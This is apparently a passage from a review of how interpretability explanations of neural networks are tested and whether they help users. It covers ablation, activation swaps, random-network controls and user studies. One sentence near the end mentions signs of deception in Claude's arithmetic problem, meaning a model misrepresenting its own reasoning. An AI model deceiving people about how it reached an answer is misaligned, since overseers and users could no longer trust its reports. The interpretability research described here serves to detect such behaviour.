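In the weakest test, researchers use the explanation to predict the network's answers to inputs that were not used to find the explanation, and count how often the predictions are right.

Testing a rule on new inputs is a good way to discard explanations, because a rule that fails probably describes a coincidence in the old inputs. Passing is weak evidence that the rule describes what caused the decisions, since even a rule about windows could agree with the toy classifier on every photograph in a test set.

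### A rule that holds 95% of the time

Suppose a mining algorithm finds the rule "if neurons A and B are on, then living room". Both neurons are on in 400 photographs, and the network labels 380 of these as living rooms, so the rule's confidence is 95%. Researchers then set A and B to zero in all 400 and run the network again. The label changes from living room to bedroom in eight photographs, or 2% of the decisions.

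The two percentages are compatible because confidence describes a correlation, while removal tests for a cause. The explanation a user may receive depends on the photograph.

| | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 living rooms that changed | "Switching off this signal changed the answer." | "This signal is the only reason for the answer." |
| The 372 that did not | "The network usually gives this answer when the signal is present, but switching the signal off made no difference here." | "The network gave this answer because of the signal", or "The signal played no part." |

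Even for the first row, researchers should compare the result with the effect of switching off random pairs of neurons, because the eight photographs may have been borderline cases in which almost any disturbance would change the decision. If switching off random pairs also changes 2% of decisions, there is nothing special about A and B. The estimate is also imprecise, since eight changes out of 400 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

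Munigety (2026) found a real case much like this one in *From Correlation to Cause*. The paper proposes five stages for testing a feature: write down in advance what would count as success, find candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the tests on altered inputs, and try the features as monitors. Munigety applied them to GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that is tiny by current standards. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ring to", where the right answer is "Mary".

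A sparse autoencoder trained on 2,000 of these sentences produced at least one feature for each of the 16 names. Each feature's average activation was 30 to 52 when its name was the right answer and at most 7 when its name was the wrong one. By the standards of rule mining, these features would be excellent explanations.

As expected, removing a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by 0.67 on average when the feature's own name was the answer, and hardly affected other sentences. But the preference was about 3.7 to begin with, and when Munigety removed fifteen features at once, it fell only to 3.33. The model still chose the right name in 98.4% of the sentences, down from 100%. The fifteen features accounted for 31% of the variance in the activation, so the rest of the activation may well have carried the names too.

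The most selective features were not the most influential. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, but removing it caused a drop of only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19, and removing it caused a drop of 1.16. Across ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56, though with so few features, one that strong would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

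Rewording the sentences left the features almost as active as before, but reduced the average effect of removing one from 0.89 to 0.42. Each of the ten features could still perfectly separate sentences in which its name was the answer from sentences that did not contain the name. A feature can therefore reliably indicate what the model is about to answer without explaining well why it gives that answer.

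### How removal can mislead

Removing a neuron can have little effect, even if that neuron caused the decision, when the network has a backup. In one version of the toy classifier, for example, the scores depend on the larger of two sofa neurons' activations, so one neuron can make up for the loss of the other. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect in language models. To guard against it, they usually remove groups of neurons as well as single ones, but a large network has far too many groups to try them all.

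Setting a neuron to zero can also make it appear to affect an answer when it doesn't. Suppose every real photograph gives the window neuron an activation of at least 0.2, and the trained network has a connection that adds 3 to the bedroom score whenever that neuron drops below 0.1. No real photograph triggers this connection, but setting the neuron to zero does, and the bedroom score rises from −0.7 to 2.3, above the living-room score of 1.7. A tester would conclude that the network relied on the window, even though no window in any real photograph could have affected the answer.

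Setting a neuron's activation to zero is convenient in an experiment, but zero is an abnormal value for many neurons. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by substituting the neuron's average activation or, better, its activation on another input.

### Swapping in an activation from another input

In a photograph of a bedroom with no sofa, the bed neuron is at 0.6 and both sofa neurons are at zero. The living-room score is −0.6 and the bedroom score is 1.2. Copying one sofa neuron's value of 0.9 from the living-room photograph raises the living-room score to 1.2 and lowers the bedroom score to 0.3, so the answer changes to "living room". The same happens with the other sofa neuron, so swapping identifies two causes that removing one neuron at a time had missed. Copying in the window activation of 0.8 changes nothing.

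A swap is also a more demanding test because the explanation must predict the new answer, not just that something will change. When Anthropic replaced Texas with California, the explanation implied that the new answer would be "Sacramento". Researchers often report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps whose result the explanation predicts correctly.

Munigety ran a model on pairs of sentences that differed only in their names, and copied the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, from one run into the other. This shifted the model's preference by 102% of the difference between the two runs, and by 96% when the sentences were reworded. The head is therefore a much more reliable part of the explanation than the features for individual names.

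Swapping also produces unnatural activations, since the altered network represents a sofa from one photograph and a bed from another. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over this problem. Makelov and colleagues had warned that some swaps may work by opening a pathway that the network does not normally use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found this way still let researchers predict and control the model. That is a fair defence for an engineer who wants control, but it doesn't help an end user who wants to know why the network made a particular decision.

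### What is enough, and what would change the answer

A set of concepts is *sufficient* if the model's answer stays the same when all other concepts are erased, and *necessary* if the answer changes when the set itself is erased. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for the minimal sets of both kinds, meaning sets from which no concept can be dropped without losing that property. A minimal sufficient set is an *abductive* explanation, and a minimal necessary set is a *contrastive* explanation.

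If a network has two sofa neurons and either is enough for the answer "living room", that answer has two abductive explanations, one for each neuron. It has one contrastive explanation, which contains both neurons because both must change to change the answer. Testing sets of neurons therefore accounts for neurons that back each other up. Users who wonder why the network gave an answer need an abductive explanation, while those who want a different answer need a contrastive one.

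The search could be extremely slow, because researchers would have to try every combination of the other concepts to be sure that a set is enough, and 20 other concepts have more than a million combinations. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original answer. Under this assumption, a single run with all the other concepts erased shows whether the set is enough. They provide evidence for the assumption, but a concept that counts against the answer, as the bed does in the toy classifier, could violate it.

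The concepts come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns a phrase such as "a photo of a forest" into a direction, and a learned formula translates between CLIP's activations and those of the classifier under study. The researchers tested three image classifiers on everyday photographs and satellite images. A few short explanations covered most of the images in a group and also applied to new images for which the classifier behaved the same way.

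For some pictures of ships, the network still answered "ship" when only the concept "harbour" was left, and for some pictures of deer, "forest" was enough to keep the answer. Both concepts describe the background, so a user who learns this has good reason to distrust the network on a picture of a ship on a trailer. The explanations depend on how well the erasure works, though, and Canizales and colleagues note that erasing one concept can disturb others in practice. The explanations also can't include a cause that is missing from the chosen vocabulary.

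### Proof over a region of inputs

All these tests examine particular inputs, but for the toy classifier one line of algebra covers every photograph. The living-room score is the higher one when

2 × sofa − bed > 2 × bed − sofa

which simplifies to sofa > bed. It follows that any photograph with the sofa neuron on and the bed neuron at zero gets the label "living room", whatever the window neuron does.

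*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* looks for statements of this kind in real networks. A pattern marks each neuron as on, off or free to be either, and a verification program tries to prove that every input matching the pattern gets the same label. The basic algorithm starts with a pattern that fixes every neuron it can. It then frees one neuron at a time and keeps the change if the proof still succeeds. Given "sofa on, bed off, window on", it would free the window neuron and keep the other two fixed.

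One test used a network that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Conventional proofs cover a small box around a known input. In one region of encounters where the right advice is a weak left turn, boxes around three known inputs covered 4.23% of the encounters. An activation pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%. Removing the pattern's constraints on unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43%, which still left about two-thirds of the region without a guarantee.

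VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, was already too large for the verification program, so the researchers could only estimate which neurons a minimal pattern would need, using images altered slightly to make the network fail. Formal guarantees for explanations of a current chatbot are therefore a long way off.

A successful proof guarantees the network's prediction for every input in its region, including inputs that nobody has tried, but guarantees nothing outside it. For example, the pattern "sofa on, bed off" does not cover the original toy photograph, because its bed neuron is faintly on at 0.1. A proof also doesn't show that the neurons are named correctly. If the sofa neuron responds to the fronts of cars, the proof still holds, and the network will label some photographs of parked cars as living rooms.

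### The same test on an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a convincing explanation of one cannot reflect learned behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases where heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and tests that intervene on the network produced such explanations. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

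*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models with ones trained on several random versions of each model. The language models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each feature. The model then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in a passage activated the feature.

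For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while a control that fed the network pure noise scored close to chance. The trained and random versions' scores differed more for smaller models. Many features of the random networks responded to a single word. One responded to "trainers", and its description began with people who train others, although one of the passages that activated it most was about Asics shoes.

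These features are real in a limited sense, because even random weights pass on some information about the input word, but the features don't reflect anything the network has learned. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, but the description scores did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained networks, but conclude that a high average score does not prove it.

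In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder with one in which they kept some of the weights at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
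| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most troubling because it comes from interventions. However, one of the partly random versions let each feature's direction move up to about 37 degrees from where it started, so some learning was still possible. In a separate test on artificial data, where the researchers knew all 3,200 true features, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

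Swap tests can fail this control too. They need a map that links the network's activations to the steps of the proposed explanation, and researchers usually allow only simple, linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allowed complex ones. Randomly initialised language models, which could not complete a sentence with the right name, then reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on that task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit. The paper also proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will fit any network to any algorithm. A flexible enough map can supply the structure that the network lacks, so a perfect score is weak evidence for the explanation unless the map is simple.

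Networks with random weights also provide a better baseline for probes than guessing. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than the same probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A word such as "terrible" reveals a review's verdict before the network has computed anything. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers of the real model did significantly better than those on the random copies.

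The comparison produces a p-value, which measures how easily a random network could match the result:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

B is the number of random networks, and k is how many of them score at least as well as the real one. If 30 out of 100 do, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the finding is unconvincing. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them scores at least as well as the real one (1/21 is about 0.048).

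### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation of a trained network can pass every control. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to answer 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that reproduced its answers perfectly when run alone. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 possible explanations.

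Swap tests ruled out some explanations but still left more than one. The researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found that both fitted the network. They found 159 ways to locate the algorithms in it with perfect accuracy. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

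The simplest explanation that reproduces a network's answers can be wrong. If researchers test the two sofa neurons only by checking whether part of the network can reproduce the answers, each neuron alone passes, and so do both together. Choosing the simplest explanation would rule out the pair but give no way to decide between the single neurons. Swapping an activation into each neuron shows that both can change the answer, so the correct explanation is the longest one, which includes both neurons.

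Méloux and colleagues use a similar example to argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers first state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure errors. The best explanation, e, is the one with the smallest average error:

L(e) = average over the questions of D(the network's answer, the answer that e predicts)

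D measures how far apart the two answers are. The question might be what label a photograph gets, or what label it would get with a given activation swapped in. Adding questions of the second kind ruled out the single sofa neurons.

This framing separates four faults that are easy to confuse: the researchers may have tested too few inputs, none of the explanations they considered may fit well, several may fit equally well, or they may have measured one thing and claimed another, such as using a probe's accuracy to make a claim about causes. Larger samples fix only the first fault. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the remaining error, a range of uncertainty, a comparison with random networks and, where several explanations fit, all of them. Many of these checks take little computation because they reuse stored activations or need only one more run of the network.

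When several explanations all predict a network's behaviour, an engineer may not mind which one is true, but it can matter a great deal to the person affected. Suppose a network refuses a loan, and the applicant's low income and high debt are each enough for a refusal. A letter that mentions only the debt would pass a test of sufficiency, but the applicant would still be refused after paying off the debt.

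## Do these explanations help the people who read them?

The loan applicant might find the letter about debt clear, believe it and trust the lender more, but the lender would still refuse them next time. A study that measured only clarity and trust would count the letter as a success.

Studies of explanations often mix four outcomes. People may like an explanation, or trust the network more after reading it. They may learn to predict what the network will do, which researchers test with forward simulation. They may do a task better with the network's help. They may also get better at knowing when to reject its answer.

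Suppose someone has to choose between two labels for each of 100 photographs. Alone they get 75 right, while a network gets 80. If an explanation persuades them to follow the network every time, their trust and their score both rise, but they accept all 20 of its mistakes. If they instead rejected 10 of those mistakes and two of the correct answers, they would score 88.

### Trust and approval

Trust is easy to measure because researchers can ask people to rate it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, a 2020 paper that groups images by their activations, did this with photographs of magnetic tiles. In each of 419 trials, one of 16 participants saw a tile, the network's decision on whether it was defective, and three training images as supporting evidence. They then rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.59 with randomly chosen images,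 3.67 with images that the network had processed similarly to the tile, and 3.91 with similar images whose label also matched the decision.

That last step is a questionable way to earn trust. If the network classifies a cracked tile as sound, the most similar training images may well show defective tiles, which the filter removes. The network was right about 94% of the time, but the study does not report trust separately for correct and incorrect verdicts, so the examples may also have increased people's trust in its mistakes. Every trial included examples of some kind, so the study also can't show that examples are better than none.

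*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets non-experts browse concepts mined from an image classifier. The ten participants had no expertise in deep learning, but nine were graduate students in computer science. In sessions that averaged 86 minutes, they explored the concepts, completed three analysis tasks and rated the tool, mostly favourably. A couple of them discovered that the dataset contained tigers mislabelled as tiger cats. But some concepts were collections of patches that participants could not make sense of, which slowed them down. One participant asked why the letters on a police van counted against the label "police van", which the tool could not explain. The study did not measure whether participants could use the tool to predict the network's behaviour or make better decisions.

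People can trust a program more without feeling that they understand it better. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested 213 people with a program that suggests which settings to try next in an optimisation task. Trust rose significantly when the program explained its suggestions, with no significant difference between charts, rules and sentences, but ratings of how understandable and predictable the program was did not rise as consistently. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers that a language model had written from retrieved documents, and the answer they trusted more was not always the better one.

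### Learning to predict the network

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a stricter test and ran it with 1,150 online participants. People first study images together with the network's labels, and some of them also see explanations. They then predict the network's labels for new images with no explanations in view. If the explanations stayed on the screen, they could give away the answers, and people could score well without having learned anything about the network. The result is a utility score:

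utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

The researchers combined the scores from three sessions. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. To test whether highlighting of any kind would help, they showed a control group maps that were unrelated to the network.

The three tasks represent different uses. In one, a network used the background to tell huskies from wolves, and people had to discover this bias. In another, a network classified leaves that are hard for untrained people to tell apart. In the third, a network had mislabelled half of a set of fox pictures, and people had to work out when it made mistakes.

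The 2021 study tested six kinds of heat map. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, then applied the same test to concepts mined from activations. CRAFT cuts images with the same predicted label into crops, records a list of activations for each crop, and looks for a small number of directions that can approximately rebuild all the lists:

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each row of A holds one crop's activations, each column of W is the direction of one concept, and U records how much of each concept each crop contains. U and W cannot contain negative numbers, so concepts can be added to represent a crop but never subtracted. The researchers rank the concepts by randomly weakening them and measuring how much the network's output varies. Readers see typical crops for each concept and a heat map of where it appears.

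| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best heat map for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE, an earlier concept method | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped a lot on huskies, where people trained with it predicted the network's decisions correctly 94% of the time on average, compared with 62% for people trained without explanations. On leaves, CRAFT barely beat the best heat maps. On foxes, no method helped, and average accuracy was 52% with CRAFT and 47% with ACE, compared with 60% for people who had no explanations. The scores for heat maps and for people without explanations are the same as in the 2021 study, so the CRAFT groups were probably recruited separately, which makes small differences hard to trust.

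One plausible reason for the pattern is that "snow" is easy to see and name, while whatever confused the network about foxes is not. Colin and colleagues had found something similar for heat maps. The usual measures of faithfulness did not predict when a map would help people, but measures of the map's complexity, or of how hard it was to see *what* it highlighted, predicted failures better.

Fel and colleagues also ran an easier test, asking people to find the odd one out among five crops. Thirty-six machine-learning experts found it 70% of the time and 37 lay people 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The crops that make up a concept evidently look alike even to lay people. But someone can pass this test without knowing anything about how the network uses the concept.

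### When highlights mislead

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, got a much worse result for mined concepts. They asked people which properties of an image the network relied on, rather than whether they would approve the network for use, because pilot participants had approved networks they knew were biased.

To know the right answers, the researchers invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape were also partial clues to the animal. They then changed one property at a time and recorded how often the network's answer flipped. Changing the legs flipped 42% of answers, colour 7% and shape 4%. Changing the background also flipped an answer occasionally, but in no consistent direction.

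Participants had to say whether each of five properties was relevant to the network. The analysis included 192 of the 240 people who completed the study, each of whom saw one of three displays:

| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50 images sorted by the network's score | 80.8% |
| Images altered step by step to change the network's answer | 84.5% |
| Mined concepts with highlighted regions | 32.2% |

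The mined concepts misled people, who did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. About 81% of those who saw the concepts wrongly thought the background mattered, and 54% wrongly thought the position of the legs did not. Overall, the altered images did not help significantly more than the simple grid of sorted images, which requires no access to activations, but they helped more people notice that the legs and colour mattered.

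Participants' comments suggest why the concepts failed. Many expected a relevant feature to stand out on its own, but the highlighting often covered the entire animal, so it could equally have indicated colour, shape or posture. This is a familiar problem with heat maps, which show where a relevant feature is without identifying it. In the husky task, by contrast, the snow and the animal were in different parts of the picture.

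The comparison was also hard for concepts. Sixt and colleagues designed the images so that important properties overlapped, and predicted that the concepts would do worse than the grid. The five concepts they showed correlated only 0.21 to 0.34 with the network's score, so even a perfect reader could not have learned much from them. The study is strong evidence that mined concepts can fail badly, but weaker evidence about how often this happens.

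People who don't understand why a word is highlighted may come up with their own reason. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, showed eight participants hotel reviews, a classifier's verdict on whether each was fake, and the words that had counted most toward that verdict. One of those words was "Chicago", although all the hotels were in Chicago. All eight were confused, and their guesses about why the words mattered were inconsistent with one another and often wrong.

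The researchers then added sentences from a language model describing a possible pattern behind each word, for example that fake reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names. Participants began to reason about such patterns, and most accepted some and rejected others. In a larger study of 220 people, those who learned the patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without the classifier's help than those who saw only the words.

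The words came from a simple classifier that has no neurons and gives each word a weight, but a list of active features with one-word labels would leave readers with a similar gap to fill. Filling that gap with a language model's conjecture is also risky. Qu and colleagues checked that the suggested patterns help to identify fake reviews, but this does not show that the patterns describe how the classifier works.

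### Predicting a text classifier

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a forward-simulation study on text. The paper's classifier, ECO-Concept, learns its own concepts during training and bases its answers on them. Language models check whether each concept makes sense, and training continues until the concepts become easier to describe. The rival methods Cockatiel and Concept-Shap extract concepts from an already trained classifier.

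The classifiers had rated 20 beer reviews as positive or negative and sorted 20 news articles into four topics. The 24 participants first judged these texts without help, then used one method's explanations to predict the classifier's output.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.808 | 0.708 |
| Concept-Shap | 0.833 | 0.783 |
| Cockatiel | 0.967 | 0.833 |
| ECO-Concept | 0.983 | 0.867 |

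All the explanations were associated with better predictions, and ECO-Concept scored highest. But each method received only 60 answers per task, with three people answering each question. ECO-Concept led Cockatiel by one answer on beer reviews and two on news. It led Concept-Shap by more, with nine answers on beer reviews and five on news.

The explanations also stayed visible and showed how much each concept contributed to each label, so participants may have read the model's output from them without learning a rule they could apply to new texts. Colin and colleagues prevented this by hiding explanations during the test.

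With Cockatiel's explanations, participants predicted the labels of beer reviews far more accurately than without an explanation, but their average confidence fell from 4.52 to 4.13. Measuring only confidence would have made the explanations look harmful.

### Networks that decide from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a network built to predict named concepts first and to decide from those concepts alone. It has two parts:

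c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The first part, g, turns an input x into a list of concept values c, usually between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The second part, f, turns those values into an answer y and is often a weighted sum. Training usually requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the right answer.

The toy classifier works this way because its three neurons have names and its scores depend only on them. Suppose a blanket covers most of a sofa, so the sofa neuron has a value of 0.1, and the network mistakes part of the sofa for a bed, so the bed neuron has a value of 0.3. The living-room score is 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1, the bedroom score is 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the answer is "bedroom". A user who sees the sofa can set the sofa neuron to 1. The living-room score then becomes 1.7, the bedroom score becomes −0.4, and the answer changes to "living room".

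The main attraction of concept bottleneck models is that people can correct the network. Early evaluations automatically replaced wrong concept values with the right ones and found that the model's accuracy rose. They did not test whether people would make the right corrections or benefit from them.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this with 12 people trained in dermatology and 104 lay people. The lay participants played blackjack with a model that recognised the cards and suggested moves. The model chose the best move 99% of the time for some participants and 81% of the time for others.

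Participants who saw the concepts played better than those who saw only the suggested move. With the good model, their accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 84.6% for the other group. With the poor model, it was 81.4%, compared with 78.1%. The difference just reached significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), one of several tests in a study with only 13 people per group. Changing the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy, but it was associated with more agreement with the model. The researchers see this as a sign that people sometimes trusted the model too much.

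The dermatology participants had to tell a dangerous skin cancer from a harmless growth in ten images, seven of which the model labelled correctly. They agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time on images where they changed a concept, compared with 82% on the other images. Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped people match their trust to the model's real accuracy, but people may also have changed concepts when they already doubted the answer. Making changes did not clearly improve their diagnoses. The seven participants who changed concepts averaged 78.6% accuracy, and the five who never did averaged 78.0%.

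Corrections often made the list of concepts more accurate without improving the model's answer. The participants and the model weighted the same concepts differently, so correcting the concept that a person considered decisive might hardly affect the model's answer.

### Fraudulent emails and sparrows

The larger study by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, separates the effect of the concepts from the effect of having any help. In it, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 identified two species of sparrow. The models used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

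| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help beat no help and did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no help, and neither was significantly better than the answer alone. Most of the gain in the table therefore comes from having a model that is right 80% of the time, and concepts add at most a few points.

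When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. This is the clearest evidence in the study that an explanation can help people reject a wrong answer, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

The sparrow results do not repeat it. People who saw fixed concepts were right about 90% of the birds that the model labelled correctly, and 82% of all birds. Since two birds in ten were ones the model got wrong, their accuracy on those must have been about 50%:

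0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82

The same calculation gives about 69% for people who had no help. These figures are rough because they come from rounded percentages, and the difference was not statistically significant. Still, concepts may have made people more likely to follow the model in both directions.

Being able to change the concepts helped some people with the sparrows. Participants changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right, so they mostly used the feature as intended. They were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. With emails, where people could reasonably disagree about whether a message conveys "time pressure", changing concepts made no difference to accuracy.

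About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Leaving them out raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. This comparison is no longer fully randomized, because people who choose to change concepts may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues point out that leaving out such people made no such difference for emails, so carefulness alone probably doesn't explain the result.

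### From built-in concepts to mined ones

Patterns mined from an ordinary network rarely meet these favourable conditions. A concept bottleneck model is built so that its concepts affect the answer, and changing one has a predictable result. A mined concept may only correlate with the answer, and other parts of the network can carry the same information. This seemed to happen in GPT-2 small, where removing fifteen name features hardly changed the model's choices. Correcting a mined concept might therefore change the displayed explanation but not the answer.

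Bogani and colleagues also had better concept names than mining provides. They chose six concepts from existing labels, and for the sparrows they picked images in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. Mining doesn't allow this control. Sun and colleagues used a language model to check whether the 20 concepts that Cockatiel found for each of seven datasets had a clear meaning. Only 35% to 65% passed, depending on the dataset, compared with 60% to 85% for ECO-Concept, whose training rewards readable concepts.

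The findings about people are more likely to carry over to concepts mined after training. There is little reason to expect users to explore mined concepts more eagerly than built-in ones, or to cope better with vague names. So the small gain from showing concepts with the answer, rather than the answer alone, is probably an overestimate for mined concepts.

One advantage of mining is that it can reveal concepts nobody thought to include. A concept bottleneck model's explanation for telling huskies from wolves would include snow only if its designers had put "snow" on the list, whereas CRAFT helped people discover a background shortcut without any list. That makes mined concepts more promising for finding hidden patterns in how a network decides than for helping someone decide about a single case. None of these studies measured whether mined concepts help people reject wrong answers.

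### Do wrong explanations raise trust as well?

A common criticism is that explanations make people trust a system whether or not the explanations are correct. To test this, researchers have to vary whether the explanation is correct and keep the rest of the display the same. Most studies vary something else, such as whether an explanation is shown or whether the system's answer is correct.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) varied the explanations that participants read. Participants judged how large a model's error was likely to be, using its inputs, its performance figures and scores for how much each input had contributed. Some also read an explanation that a language model had written for that case, and others read one written for a different case.

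| Written explanation | Answers | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this case | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For another case | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither explanation improved accuracy. People were significantly more confident with the right explanation than with none, while the increase with the wrong explanation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two explanations. This fits the criticism, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference, and confidence in one's own answer is not quite the same as trust in the system.

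Two other studies deliberately included uninformative explanations. In the 2020 tile study, random training images produced much less trust than similar ones, so people do not trust just anything that accompanies an answer. But people can easily see that random images are irrelevant, and they may not notice when a fluent paragraph describes the wrong case. Colin and colleagues found that maps unrelated to the network did not help people predict it, but they did not measure trust.

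Studies that vary whether the AI's *answer* is correct show that a persuasive explanation can do harm. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied decisions about tutoring, written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's correct suggestions and less likely to reject its incorrect ones. Novices relied on the AI more than experts did, which raised their overall accuracy but also led them to accept more of its mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation.

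Explanations do not always raise trust. In both of Bogani and colleagues' experiments, overall trust was about the same whether people saw the concepts or only the answer. Participants who changed at least one concept were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen it miss things that were plainly there. In the TalkTuner study, signs of stereotyping also lowered trust. An explanation that people can check against something they can see lets them lose trust for a good reason. A paragraph of fluent reasoning gives them less to check, and a sentence translated from activations gives them almost nothing, because they cannot see the activations.

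## How much of the computation does a usable explanation leave out?

Showing people the activations behind an explanation would not help them check it, because there are too many. Llama 2 Chat 13B, the model behind the TalkTuner dashboard, has 40 layers, and each layer passes on 5,120 values for every token. That makes 204,800 values per token, or about 61 million for a 300-token conversation, not counting the neurons inside each layer. Chen and colleagues' dashboard reduces these values to four attributes.

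The values for one token typically take up about 410,000 bytes. The dashboard's main view, ignoring the percentages, fits in a single byte because it has only 240 possible states. Each attribute shows either one of its two to four categories or "unknown" (5 × 3 × 4 × 4).

This comparison exaggerates the loss, because most of those numbers have nothing to do with whether the chatbot represents the user as a man, and one good reading could be enough to determine this. A more useful measure is how much of the model's behaviour the displayed part accounts for. Chen and colleagues showed that changing an attribute can change an answer, but we can't tell from this how much of an ordinary answer depends on the four attributes. For example, advice about an outfit for a birthday party may depend mostly on the words "birthday" and "outfit".

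### Who decides what to leave out

Developers decide which layer to read. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes on every layer and found that accuracy generally rose with depth. To steer the model, they changed layers 20 to 29, which they chose by trying a few questions. The layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the one where it affects the answer, so a dashboard can show an accurate reading that explains little about why the model gave that answer.

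They also decide which token to read. In Claude's arithmetic problem, a description taken before the answer would have missed the signs of deception.

An explanation can use a single neuron, a feature or a direction across a whole layer. An explanation based on one neuron may leave out information that the network spreads over many. A direction can combine information from the whole layer, but it may also mix two properties that usually occur together, such as education and wealth.

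The explanation can only use categories that its designers chose in advance. Chen and colleagues chose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status because these are culturally central and influence decisions such as hiring and lending. Their category "adult" runs from 18 to 64, so the display cannot show whether the chatbot represents a user as a student or as someone close to retirement.

Finally, a designer decides how many reasons to show. By default, TalkTuner displays only the top guess for each attribute, to avoid overwhelming people. Its probes for "male" and "female" are separate, so both can give low readings, which would suggest that the chatbot represents the user as neither. The default view hides this possibility because it shows only the higher reading. Users can open a menu to see the other reading, but they can't choose the layer, the token or the list of attributes.

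### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

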